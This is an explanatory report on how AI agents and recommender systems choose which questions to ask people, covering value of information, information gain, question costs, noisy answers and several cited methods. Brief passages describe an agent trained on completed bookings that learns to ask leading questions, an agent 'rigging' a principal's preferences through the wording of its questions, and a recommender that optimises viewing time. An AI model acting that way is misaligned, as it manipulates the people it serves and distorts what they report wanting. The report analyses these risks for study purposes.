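# Asking a person what they want when their time is scarce: choosing questions, biased answers and unstable preferences

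## The problem of questioning someone whose time is short

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them, usually so that someone or something else can decide for them. A doctor does it before recommending a treatment, and a shop's website does it by showing two cameras and recording which one the customer clicks. Much of the recent work concerns software agents that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These agents can now book travel, buy things and write code for their users.

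People often give agents incomplete tasks. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example of a request to book a flight to London, which doesn't specify the budget, the departure time or the traveller's tolerance for layovers. Even a more capable agent has to guess or ask if only the traveller knows these details, and answering twenty questions could take the traveller as long as booking the flight alone.

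One person may also have several agents at work at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that stop at the same moment and wait for the same developer. One needs the time zone that defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs the rule on whether a shopper may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The paper cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Competition among agents for people's attention is therefore probably growing.

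In this report, the *agent* is the system that asks questions and then acts, and the *principal* is the person it acts for and whose preferences it is trying to learn. The agent's *belief* is a probability distribution over what the principal might want. Its *response model* is its assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the principal wants. The *question cost* is the time, effort or interruption that a question imposes on the principal.

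### What an answer is worth

Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), proposed to price information by the improvement it brings to a decision. On this approach the *value of information* (VoI) of a question is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. Write θ for what the principal wants, b(θ) for the probability that the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for how good action a is for a principal who wants θ. Then acting now is worth

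V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

Each possible answer y to a question q would turn the belief b into a new belief b_y by Bayes' rule. Averaging the response model over the current belief gives p(y | q, b), the probability of hearing that answer. So

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent should ask a question q only when VoI(q) is greater than c, the value of the person's time that the question takes. With several questions to choose from, it picks the one with the largest VoI(q) − c, and if none is positive, it stops asking and acts. A question is valuable only because the agent can act differently after different answers, so VoI(q) is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard.

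Suppose a flight-booking agent assigns a 70% probability to its principal wanting the cheap fare and 30% to their wanting a more expensive ticket that allows changes. A right choice is worth 10 and a wrong one 2. Booking the cheap fare at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. A truthful answer lets the agent book correctly in either case, which raises the expected value to 10. The value of information (VoI) is therefore 2.4, so the question is worth asking if asking it subtracts 1.

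Now suppose past bookings have made the agent 95% sure. Acting at once is worth 9.6, so the VoI falls to 0.4 and the same question is no longer worth asking, even though one booking in twenty will be wrong. With these numbers, the agent should stop asking once its confidence passes 87.5%, but that threshold doesn't apply generally. If a wrong ticket were worth −90 instead of 2 (because the principal would miss a wedding, say), the VoI at 95% confidence would be 5 and the agent should ask. Dong and colleagues object to fixed confidence thresholds because someone has to retune them for each task and because they don't account for how bad a mistake would be.

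Howard imagined a clairvoyant who reveals an uncertain fact for a fee, and pointed out that no real investigation of that fact is worth more than the most one should pay the clairvoyant. For the 70% agent that maximum is 2.4, so a question about the fare isn't worth asking if it costs more than that, however well someone words it.

People don't always answer correctly, which lowers the value of asking. If the principal answers correctly only 80% of the time, an agent that knows this can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 after asking, and the VoI falls from 2.4 to 0.8, below the cost of 1. The agent is about 90% sure of the cheap fare after hearing "cheap" but only 63% sure of the flexible one after hearing "flexible", which is just enough to change the booking. At 70% reliability, a "flexible" answer makes the two fares equally likely to be right, so the agent has no reason to switch and the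 VoI is zero.

Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) prove in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* that, by the agent's own estimate, asking a question cannot make its decision worse. The agent's current belief is the average of the beliefs that the possible answers would produce, so an agent that ignores the answer does no worse than before, and one that uses it well may do better. The proof assumes that the agent's model of how people answer is correct, and asking can make the decision worse only if that model is wrong. For example, if the agent trusts every answer but the principal is right only 60% of the time, the agent gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, less than the 7.6 it had before asking.

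So the choice of response model matters a good deal. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, work through the usual candidates for questions in which a person picks from a list. In a noiseless model the person always picks the best option. In a constant-noise model each inferior option has the same small chance of being picked, however bad it is. The logistic model ties mistakes to stakes, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

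1 / (1 + e^(−γ[u(x) − u(y)])),

where u is the person's utility and γ sets how sharply they discriminate. With a difference in utility of 1/γ people choose wrongly about 27% of the time, and with a difference of 5/γ less than 1% of the time. The logistic model is the kinder assumption, since it puts most of the errors where they do least harm. Whether it is true of a given principal is an empirical matter.

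### Information gain

An agent could instead ask whatever most reduces its uncertainty. *Information gain* is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y p(y | q, b) H(b_y), where H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log₂ b(θ).

The unit is the bit. A truthful answer to a yes-or-no question yields one bit if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The formula includes neither U nor any action.

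Suppose the flight agent thinks its principal is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, and that the right seat is worth 0.2 and the wrong one 0. A truthful answer gives the agent one bit of information but raises the expected value only from 0.1 to 0.2. The fare question yields less information but is worth 24 times as much.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | VoI |
|---|---|---|
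| Seat, 50/50, truthful answer | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Fare, 70% sure, truthful answer | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Fare, 95% sure, truthful answer | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Fare, 70% sure, answer right 80% of the time | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Fare, 70% sure, answer right 70% of the time | 0.10 | 0 |

An agent that maximises information gain asks about the seat first. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) criticise language-model assistants that choose questions this way in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, because a question can score highly and still have no bearing on the task. The seat question looks even worse under the logistic model. If γ is set so that the principal answers the fare question correctly 80% of the time, the model predicts about 51% for the seat question, because so little is at stake.

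Howard observed that Shannon's theory of communication assigns the same amount of information to losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper if the two are equally probable. His example is a firm bidding for a contract. The firm's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost exactly would add 1/96 to that profit, and learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range of the firm's cost, a difference of one bit, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the firm can use it to decide whether to win the contract.

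Information gain is still useful when nobody knows what decisions lie ahead, because it needs no utility function. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) introduced it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A VoI calculation confined to one flight also undervalues answers that stay useful. If the principal will fly forty times and the agent remembers the seat, the same answer is worth 4 in total. The remedy is to include the later flights in U rather than return to counting bits.

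The example of Howard's firm also shows that questions cannot always be valued one at a time. Knowing both the cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so an agent with several questions should ideally plan them as a sequence.

### What a question costs

The rule needs a single number for the burden of a question, in the same units as the value of the outcome. In the flight example, a burden of 1 means that the principal would give up a tenth of the value of a right ticket to avoid the question. Someone running for a meeting might set it at 5, in which case even the 70% agent should guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set this number, which is sensible but means asking the user for one more thing.

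That number combines several burdens. *Active Collaborative Filtering*, a paper on recommender systems, lists delay, bandwidth and cognitive burden as things to weigh against the expected benefit of a query. Boutilier's course slides on utility elicitation, *2534 Lecture 3* (2014), add computation and "revelation", the burden of disclosing something about oneself. A complete account of someone's preferences would take an unreasonable number of questions, but the same slides note that a good decision often needs far less.

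Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the effort of reading the question, the effort of writing an answer, and the loss from a wrong action. The last matters when the principal can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose the flight agent books the cheap fare without asking, and a principal who wanted the other ticket notices and has it changed, for a total loss of k. The expected value is 10 − 0.3k, compared with 9 for asking first, which loses 1. Acting first is better when k is below about 3.3. This depends on the principal noticing the mistake, which is a large assumption if they are too busy to answer a question.

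Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties for each period a task remains unfinished, for the agent's own search of the records, for interrupting the person, and for the time the person spends answering. An agent might ask about the fare, then find the company's travel policy in an old email and withdraw the question before the person gets to it. This saves the person the time of answering, but the notification has already interrupted them. A question that one agent could have settled by searching may also delay another agent's question that only the person can settle, and no agent can see that delay from its own task alone.

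Counting questions doesn't show whether each one was necessary or easy to read. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compares two customer-service agents that each ask one question. The first asks the customer to confirm their only order, an avoidable question. The second proposes a replacement item, which only the customer can approve. The paper treats difficulty in reading a question as a further burden.

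A highly valuable question can also take a lot of work to answer. Cohn and colleagues point out that no question is more valuable than "What is the optimal decision?", because a truthful answer settles what to do. But to answer it, the principal has to work out the whole decision themselves.

### Convenient answers and honest mistakes

Different errors in an answer can matter in different ways to an agent trying to learn from it. Howard attributed imperfect information either to a statistical effect in nature or to "incompetence or mendacity or both" in the source. His list includes errors that come from the person answering, but not errors that come from whoever chose the question.

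A *convenient answer* is one that the agent obtains because it suits somebody, not because it is accurate. It may suit the agent. Suppose the flight agent's training rewarded completed bookings, and the cheap fare takes one step to book while the flexible one takes six. "Shall I get you the cheapest?" will bring in more easy bookings than a neutral description of both tickets. If the training favours whatever wording leads to finished bookings, it will tend to produce leading questions, even without any intent to mislead. An answer can also suit the agent by fitting its model. An agent that represents travellers only by their attitude to price will ask about price, and will get answers that look consistent but contain nothing about the wedding.

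The principal may also give whichever answer is quickest. Reading the conditions of two fares takes several minutes, while tapping the option that the agent has already highlighted takes a second. Tapping may be the right choice if those minutes matter more to the principal than avoiding an occasional bad ticket, but it becomes a problem if the agent records the tap as a considered judgement.

Honest noise differs from both because its errors, such as a slip of the thumb or a misreading of "non-refundable", favour nobody. The error rates can still be the same. Suppose that principals who want the cheap fare always say so, while those who want the flexible one accept the highlighted cheap fare two times out of three because it is quicker. If 80% of answers are right, as in the noisy case above, the VoI of a single question is again 0.8. If the errors are independent slips, asking three times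 and taking the majority raises the chance of a correct booking to about 90%. But if they come from a habit of tapping the highlighted option, the principal gives the same answer all three times and the chance stays at 80%.

Errors biased in one direction are well documented. Boutilier's slides describe an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security number before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with numbers above 50 bid 60 to 120% more than those with numbers below 50. A response model that spreads errors evenly around the true value cannot represent this effect.

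### The assumption of a fixed preference

In all the formulas above, θ is fixed. The principal wants the same thing before and after the question, and the answer is evidence of it, of varying quality. Viappiani and Boutilier explicitly assume a "true" utility function behind a person's choices, and call the utility-based view a "methodological convenience". They acknowledge work in behavioural economics suggesting that people often construct their preferences while deciding, but argue that an agent still needs methods for uncovering preferences, whether people reveal them or construct them.

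That defence works as long as a different question would have produced much the same preference. Suppose the flight agent asks, "You won't need to change the ticket, will you?" The principal, who had not thought about it, decides probably not and from then on prefers the cheap fare. The answer is truthful and the booking matches it, so the outcome scores 10, as it would for a principal who had already wanted the cheap fare. A neutral question might have left the same person preferring the flexible ticket, and booking that would also have scored 10. An agent in this position can influence what it learns through its choice of question, which later theorists of learning agents call rigging.

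A preference may also change without anyone influencing it. If the principal says "cheap" on Monday and "flexible" on Thursday, and nothing about the trip has changed, the principal may have one preference but report it with noise, or may have no settled preference to report. The 80% in the flight example makes sense only if there is a settled preference for the answers to be right about. The only practical way to check is to ask the same people the same question again and see how often their answers match.

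## Asking only what could change the decision

To judge how useful a question would be, an agent needs an initial belief about the person's preferences before they have answered anything. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) bases this belief on data from other people. Medical researchers often record patients' utilities to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. The method fits a probability distribution to such records and treats the next patient as a draw from it.

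### Choosing a prenatal test

The paper's decision problem is prenatal diagnosis. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and then decides whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more than amniocentesis, but is more accurate and can be done earlier. Many clinicians used one "universal" utility function for all patients, and so recommended a test to all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

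An outcome in this problem combines the test taken, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. That makes 108 combinations, more than 70 of them realistic. The usual way to measure an outcome's utility is the *standard gamble*, a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the outcome's utility is the p at which the woman has no preference. Interviewers find this p by repeating the question with different values, so 70 outcomes would take several hundred questions.

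Each question tests one value of p, and the answer shows only whether the utility lies above or below it. The next question is usually about a different outcome. After each answer, the method recomputes the best course of action and searches for the question with the highest VoI. There are infinitely many values of p, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that only a few matter. If everything else stays fixed, the expected utility of a course of action is a straight line in the utility of any one outcome. The best course changes only where two of these lines cross, and the most valuable p is always at a crossing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses the same geometry for an assistant that is unsure whether its user needs help. There, each action's expected utility is a line in the probability that the user needs help, and the assistant should switch actions where the lines cross.

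The questions stop when the expected loss from acting now falls below a chosen threshold. If a_b is the action that looks best under the belief b, the expected loss is

L(b) = Σ_θ b(θ) [maxₐ U(θ, a) − U(θ, a_b)].

L(b) is the most that Howard's clairvoyant could charge, which is 2.4 for the flight agent that is 70% sure the cheap fare is right. No question can be worth more than L(b), so an agent that sets its threshold at the cost of one question will never stop while a question is still worth asking. But it may keep asking for too long. For example, if the principal answers correctly only 70% of the time, L(b) is still 2.4 but the VoI of the fare question is zero.

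Chajewska and colleagues used utilities that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. They fitted the starting belief to four-fifths of the women and tested the method on the rest, separately for each maternal age. With the looser of two thresholds, the method needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. One case took 16 questions, and the largest loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one.

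The questions were also fairly easy, with the easiest first. People answer a standard gamble most reliably when p is far from their point of indifference. The first question was on average 0.41 away from that point, and the third was 0.13 away.

The program looked up the answers to its questions in the 51 women's recorded utilities instead of asking the women themselves. Every answer was therefore consistent, and the reported losses were measured against those same records. Chajewska and colleagues note that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, and that many people answer inconsistently even after training. The experiment is good evidence that a decision can depend on a small part of someone's utility function, but weaker evidence about how well real patients would do after three questions.

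### Planning several questions ahead

Chajewska and colleagues value each question as if it were the last, because they consider the full calculation intractable. This shortcut can make an agent stop before it has asked anything.

Suppose the flight agent can book either a daytime direct flight, which any traveller would value at 7.5, or a much cheaper overnight flight with a stop. The overnight flight is worth 10 to someone who minds neither the night nor the stop, and 2 to anyone else. The agent assigns each dislike a 50% probability, independently of the other. The overnight flight then has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, so the agent prefers the daytime one. If it asks about the night and the traveller doesn't mind, the overnight flight's expected value rises to 6, which is still below 7.5. If the traveller does mind, the value falls to 2. The agent books the daytime flight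 in either case, so the VoI of the question is zero. The same is true of the question about the stop.

The two questions together have an expected value of 0.625, because one traveller in four minds neither of the things asked about and gains 2.5 from the change of booking. The agent asks the second question only after a favourable answer to the first, so it asks 1.5 questions on average. If each question asked subtracts 0.3, the plan has a net value of 0.175, but an agent that looks only one question ahead never finds it.

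Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, deals with this by treating the whole conversation as one decision problem. In a Markov decision process, an agent takes actions one after another, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the state. It gets noisy signals about it and acts on a belief. Here the hidden state is the principal's utility function, which never changes. Asking a question costs c(q) and produces an answer as the signal, while making the decision ends the process and pays out its utility. Leaving aside a discount for delay, the value of a belief under the best plan is

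W(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ Σ_y p(y | q, b) W(b_y) − c(q) ] },

where V(b) is, as before, the value of acting at once. W appears on both sides because each answer leaves the agent free to ask again. With V in place of W on the right, the formula reduces to the one-step rule.

Boutilier's example has a safe option worth 0.75 and six risky ones. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and the principal likes two neighbouring ones, but the agent doesn't know which two. After one answer, the best risky option is worth at most 0.725, but after two it can be worth 0.95. An agent using the one-step method therefore asks nothing and takes the safe option, whereas one using the POMDP method asks a short series of questions.

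Planning several questions ahead takes a lot of computation. Utilities vary continuously, so the possible beliefs about them can't be listed in a finite table. Each answer can also double the number of pieces needed to describe a belief, to 1,024 after ten answers. Boutilier approximates the value of each question and improves the approximation through repeated updates. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main run of 160,000 updates took 3.3 hours on a desktop computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each update took 0.57 seconds, so that run's 240,000 updates would have taken about 38 hours.

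The program did this work before questioning anyone, then picked each question in a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was so loose that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, a serious fault in a method meant to save people's time. Faster computers don't remove the underlying difficulty. Seventeen years later, Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, still described exact solutions as often intractable even for simple POMDPs.

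Other researchers have looked for ways to plan questions with less computation. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that samples possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The method looks several questions ahead, but it scores each question by how much it reduces uncertainty. It could therefore plan an efficient series of questions about the window seat even if the answers could not change the decision.

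The loss from looking only one step ahead may often be small. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) argues that the loss is small in its setting, where an assistant can ask about 5 of 15 criteria. The model accounts for how the criteria are related, so an answer about one also informs the assistant about others. The scores of five one-step strategies differed by at most 0.04, but this evidence is only indirect because none of the strategies planned a full sequence. The paper expects the loss to grow when an agent can ask far fewer questions than there are things to learn, but there is no loss when only one question is left, because the one-step rule is then exactly right.

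### Minimax regret

All of this requires a probability for every utility function the principal might have. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, make decisions without one. Their agent keeps only the set C of utility functions that fit the answers so far. The *regret* of a decision d, if the principal's utility function is u, is the amount by which d falls short of the best decision for u. The agent finds the largest regret that each decision could have and picks the decision for which this is smallest:

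MMR(C) = min_d max_{u ∈ C} [ max_{d′} EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u) ].

If the principal's utility function fits the answers, the recommended decision is at most MMR(C) worse than the best one. This guarantee holds for each individual, whereas Chajewska and colleagues' threshold limits an average over people the agent considers likely. The guarantee depends on the answers being correct, because one wrong answer can remove the principal's real utility function from C.

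Maximising expected utility and minimising maximum regret can lead to different choices. In the earlier wedding example, the agent is 95% sure that its principal wants the cheap fare, but a wrongly bought cheap ticket is worth −90. If the agent can't ask, the cheap fare still has the higher expected utility, at 5 compared with 2.4 for the flexible fare. But the cheap fare has a maximum regret of 100 and the flexible fare only 8, so an agent using minimax regret would buy the flexible fare, even if it were 99.9% sure that its principal wanted the cheap one.

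Wang and Boutilier compared ways of choosing the next standard gamble, each looking one question ahead. One scored each question by its less helpful answer, and did very badly because many questions have an answer that improves nothing. It stalled after at most five questions in every run, with an average guarantee of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another gave both answers equal weight, and sometimes kept choosing a question whose helpful answer was impossible. The best one weighted each answer by how likely it was, assuming that all remaining utilities were equally likely. This method brings probabilities back, but only to choose questions, so the guarantee still holds if they are wrong, though the agent may ask more questions than it needs to.

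This last method also can't get stuck the way one-step VoI can. Wang and Boutilier prove that as long as MMR(C) is above zero, some question is expected to reduce it. In the overnight flight example, booking the daytime flight has a maximum regret of 2.5. The answer "I do mind flying at night" reduces this to zero without changing the booking. The question therefore scores well by regret but zero by VoI, because the answer has value only as reassurance. An agent that counts reassurance will find the useful pair of questions, but it will also spend the principal's time ruling out tastes that hardly anyone has.

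In one simulation, an agent had to choose among 27 ways of bidding for three goods. After 5 questions, the true regret of its recommendation was below 0.1 on average, but it took about 20 questions to guarantee that it was below 0.1. By then the true regret was close to zero. Most of the questions in this case were therefore spent proving that the decision was good, which might be worth 15 questions before surgery but probably not before a short flight. In a travel-planning test with flights from Toronto to San Francisco, the method found the best option within four questions in every run when its assumptions about travellers' preferences were roughly accurate.

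### Which questions are enough

The one-step rule handles the daytime flight badly partly because the agent asks about one feature at a time. The agent could instead ask, "Would you rather have the daytime flight or this cheaper overnight one?" One truthful answer settles the choice and is worth the full 0.625.

Cohn and colleagues prove that when the agent asks a single question with k possible answers, none has a higher VoI than the best question of the form "Which of these k decisions is best?" They take any k-answer question and list the decision the agent would make after each answer. Offering the principal those k decisions directly does at least as well, since the principal picks the best of them. A truthful comparison between the current choice and a rival therefore always has some value if the rival might be better. A one-step agent that can ask for such comparisons will find a question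 with positive value as long as its decision could still improve, though the gain may be too small to justify asking.

The result no longer holds for a series of questions. Suppose any of four flights might be the best, and the agent can ask two questions with two answers each. Comparing two flights eliminates one, so two flights are left after two comparisons. The agent does better by first asking which group contains the best flight, such as "morning or afternoon?", and then comparing the two that remain. Cohn and colleagues prove that questions about groups of decisions always suffice, because n questions with k answers each can replace one question with kⁿ answers. Planning five yes-or-no questions therefore means choosing a good list of 32 decisions. A simple procedure that adds one decision at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the VoI of the best list.

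These proofs assume that people answer correctly, and they ignore the effort of answering. "Morning or afternoon?" is easy to answer because people already think of flights that way. A computed grouping might put two morning flights with an evening one, and the traveller would have to look at every flight in the groups to answer. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that such questions would be hard for people unless the groups match familiar categories.

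Even a choice between two decisions can be hard. Perrault and Boutilier object that asking someone for their preferred action makes them weigh costs and benefits, which is "exactly what an intelligent agent is supposed to do". A woman choosing between amniocentesis and no test must combine the probabilities of miscarriage and a missed diagnosis herself. If she instead answers a standard gamble about one outcome, the program does that arithmetic.

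### Learning the value of a question from past sessions

Recommender systems have many more users than a prenatal clinic, and they keep records of past sessions. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, trains a neural network on these records. From the questions and answers so far, the network predicts how the user will answer a given question and how much the user will like the item that the system finally recommends. The system puts these predictions straight into the VoI formula. The method is "model-free" because it doesn't represent what the user wants, so it needs no distribution over tastes and no Bayes' rule.

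Martin and colleagues tested it on two sets of film ratings and one of music reviews from Amazon, with questions such as whether the user likes science fiction. Each session had up to ten questions, and the user had a 10% chance of leaving at each step. The model-free estimates produced recommendations as good as or better than a conventional Bayesian method's, usually in less time, because the Bayesian method has to recompute its belief for every answer it considers.

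Checking every possible question one step ahead generally led to better recommendations than using tree search to sample longer sequences of questions. Exhaustive search over more than one step was feasible only for the smallest dataset, which had only a few film genres to ask about. Planning further ahead is probably also less useful when the user may leave before the second question.

Martin and colleagues simulated the users from the ratings, and their training sessions used questions picked at random. A company's real records would cover a narrower range of questions, making it harder to learn the value of a question the old system never asked. Real records would also need a measure of how much people liked the result, for which the researchers suggest surveys or substitutes such as engagement. If the substitute is time spent watching, the system will value questions by how much they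 increase viewing time, whether or not users are later glad they watched.

### Asking about what someone has just experienced

The other change concerns when to ask. In the methods above, a question takes the same effort to answer, and the answer is equally reliable, at any time. Perrault and Boutilier argue that people answer more easily and accurately about conditions they are in or have recently been in. They call questioning that uses this *experiential elicitation*. Their example is an agent that controls the heating and cooling of a home while the price of electricity changes. The agent might ask how much money the resident would need to save to accept a house one degree warmer for the next hour. The resident can answer that question more easily on a hot afternoon than in January.

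In their model, a question compares two states of the house, x and x′, which include the temperatures indoors and outdoors. Its cost is

c₁ + c₂ { |x − x′| + min_i (1 + δ)^(t−i) ( |x − x_i| + |x′ − x_i| ) } + c₃ / (1 + e^|x − x′|).

Here x_i is the state of the house at hour i, t is the present hour, and |x − x′| is the distance between two states. The first term is the fixed burden of interrupting the resident. The part in braces grows when the two states differ in many ways or are far from anything the resident has experienced, and the factor with δ gives older experience less weight. The last term is largest when the states are so alike that the resident can hardly tell them apart. The random error in the answer has the same form, but without the last term.

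The agent now has to plan its questions and actions together, because its control of the heating determines what the resident experiences. It can let the house warm by a degree and then ask. Perrault and Boutilier construct a case in which the best plan is to go first to a state that is useful only because the agent can ask a question there.

The simulation covered 1,000 hours and used weather and household data from Austin, Texas. One agent could ask a question every hour but asked only when it estimated that the question's value of information (VoI) exceeded its cost. The money amounts are net of question costs.

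| Strategy | Questions | Net reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the heating and cooling alone | 0 | $514 |
| Ask every hour | 1,000 | $664 |
| Ask every hour for the first 200 hours | 200 | $861 |
| Ask only when VoI exceeds cost | about 180 | $892 |
| Know the resident's preferences from the start | 0 | $1,248 |

The agent that asked every hour controlled the house slightly better than the selective one, but its questions cost $348 against $58. Each question cost about the same (35 and 32 cents), so the saving came from skipping questions of little value. The selective agent had only a small lead over the agent that asked its 200 questions at the start. Because that agent imposed most of the burden in the first days, giving less weight to later rewards and costs widened the lead to about 19%.

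In a longer run, the weather changed from winter to summer and back. The selective agent asked more questions when summer began but not when winter returned, because it already had the answers it needed. An agent with a fixed allowance of 250 early questions had used them up before the first hot day.

These simulations used real weather data but simulated residents. Perrault and Boutilier chose the constants for cost and error themselves, guided by psychological research on how small a difference people can notice. An agent in a real home would have to estimate these constants from the resident's behaviour, and it would have little data at first.

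## A robot that prefers questions people can answer easily

Perrault and Boutilier's agent makes a question easier by asking it at the right moment. An agent can also make it easier by offering different options. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that shows a person two or more possible movements and asks which is best. A robot that clears plates from a kitchen table, for example, has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move and how far it should stay from obstacles.

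The method describes each movement by a few numbers, such as its average speed and its distance from an obstacle. It assumes that a person gives each of these features a weight and scores a movement by the weighted total. The robot has to learn these weights, which correspond to θ. The method uses the logistic response model, in which people make more mistakes when two movements are almost equally good.

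### Volume removal

A popular method at the time chose questions by *volume removal*. If every possible set of weights is a point in a space, each answer rules out the points that don't fit it, or at least makes them less likely. The method picks the question whose answer should remove the most space on average. A question's score is

VR(q) = 1 − Σ_y p(y | q, b)².

Volume removal gives a question with K options the highest possible score, 1 − 1/K, when the robot thinks every answer is equally likely. This favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict, since an answer it can already predict teaches it nothing. But an answer may be unpredictable because the robot doesn't know what the person wants or because the person can't tell the options apart, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Bıyık and colleagues prove that offering the same movement twice gets the highest possible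 score, because the person picks each copy half the time.

The software rarely asked this useless question, but only because its search was imperfect. The search usually stopped at another question that no small change would improve, and that question could be informative. Nearly identical options were still a problem. For example, if a robot using volume removal considers all preferred speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, it asks whether the person would like it to move at 4.9 or 5.1.

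Adding an "about equal" button doesn't entirely solve this. Under the paper's model of that button, with its usual setting, a question comparing two identical movements scores 0.64, and no question with three answers can score more than 0.67.

### The robot's uncertainty minus the person's

Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead. They rewrite it in terms of the answer:

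IG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ_θ b(θ) H(y | q, θ).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over all the preferences the person might have. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person would be sure of it.

Suppose half of all users like a slow robot and half like a fast one. The robot is considering three questions:

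| Question | How users answer | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 52% choose the speed that suits them | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 2 or 8 m/s? | 95% choose the speed that suits them | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Put the plate down or drop it? | All say "put it down" | 0 | 0 |

The third question is the easiest, but the robot already knows the answer. Volume removal can't distinguish between the first two, while the second scores hundreds of times higher on information gain. Calculating information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, and it needs no extra term for how easy a question is to answer.

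This preference for easy questions comes entirely from the response model. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, assume that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how close the options are. If people were right 95% of the time about any pair of speeds, the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would also yield 0.71 bits, and a robot using information gain would have no reason to avoid it. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that how well their method works depends on how accurately it models the person, and suggest learning a separate model for each user.

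A question counts as easy here if the person is likely to choose the option that suits them, however long the choice takes. Comparing 2 with 8 metres per second is easy in this sense, but the person still has to watch both movements.

### When the robot should stop

To limit the number of questions, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(q) from the information gain. The robot looks for the question with the highest net score,

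r = max_q [ IG(q) − c(q) ],

and their theorem says that it should stop if and only if r is negative. The cost might be the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already answered, or how hard the question is to interpret.

The proof relies on overlap between answers. If each answer depends only on the person's preferences and the question, the information from a list of questions is at most the sum of what each would give if asked now. So if no question would give enough information now to justify asking it, no list of questions would either. Value of information (VoI) lacks this property, which is why the agent choosing between daytime and overnight flights could stop too early.

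However, this argument covers a list of questions fixed in advance, whereas the robot chooses each question after getting the last answer. Suppose a flight agent is 95% sure that its principal wants the cheap fare, and divides the other 5% equally among four flexible tickets. It deducts 0.3 bits for each question it asks. The best first question is "cheap or flexible?", which yields 0.29 bits on average, so r is negative and the agent stops without asking. If it did ask and the answer were "flexible", two more yes-or-no questions would identify the right ticket and yield one bit each. The agent would need them only one time in twenty, so the agent should ask, because the full plan yields 0.39 bits on average and the average deduction is 0.33.

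The theorem also requires that questions don't become less of a burden later. In practice they often do, because the first question interrupts the person and a second one straight afterwards doesn't. An agent that counts the whole interruption against the first question may never ask it, even if asking five quick questions together would be worthwhile.

The response model also affects when the robot stops asking. Pallone and colleagues prove that, with their kind of noise, choosing the most informative question each time is also the best plan for a whole series, provided the agent can invent any options. It can then always find a question that divides the remaining possibilities in half, and each such question yields the same number of bits. If the agent keeps asking as long as a question yields more than some fixed minimum, and that minimum is below this number, it never stops and eventually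 asks about differences of a millimetre per second. Under the logistic model, questions get harder to answer as the remaining possibilities get closer together, so they yield less information and the robot stops.

### Simulations and user studies

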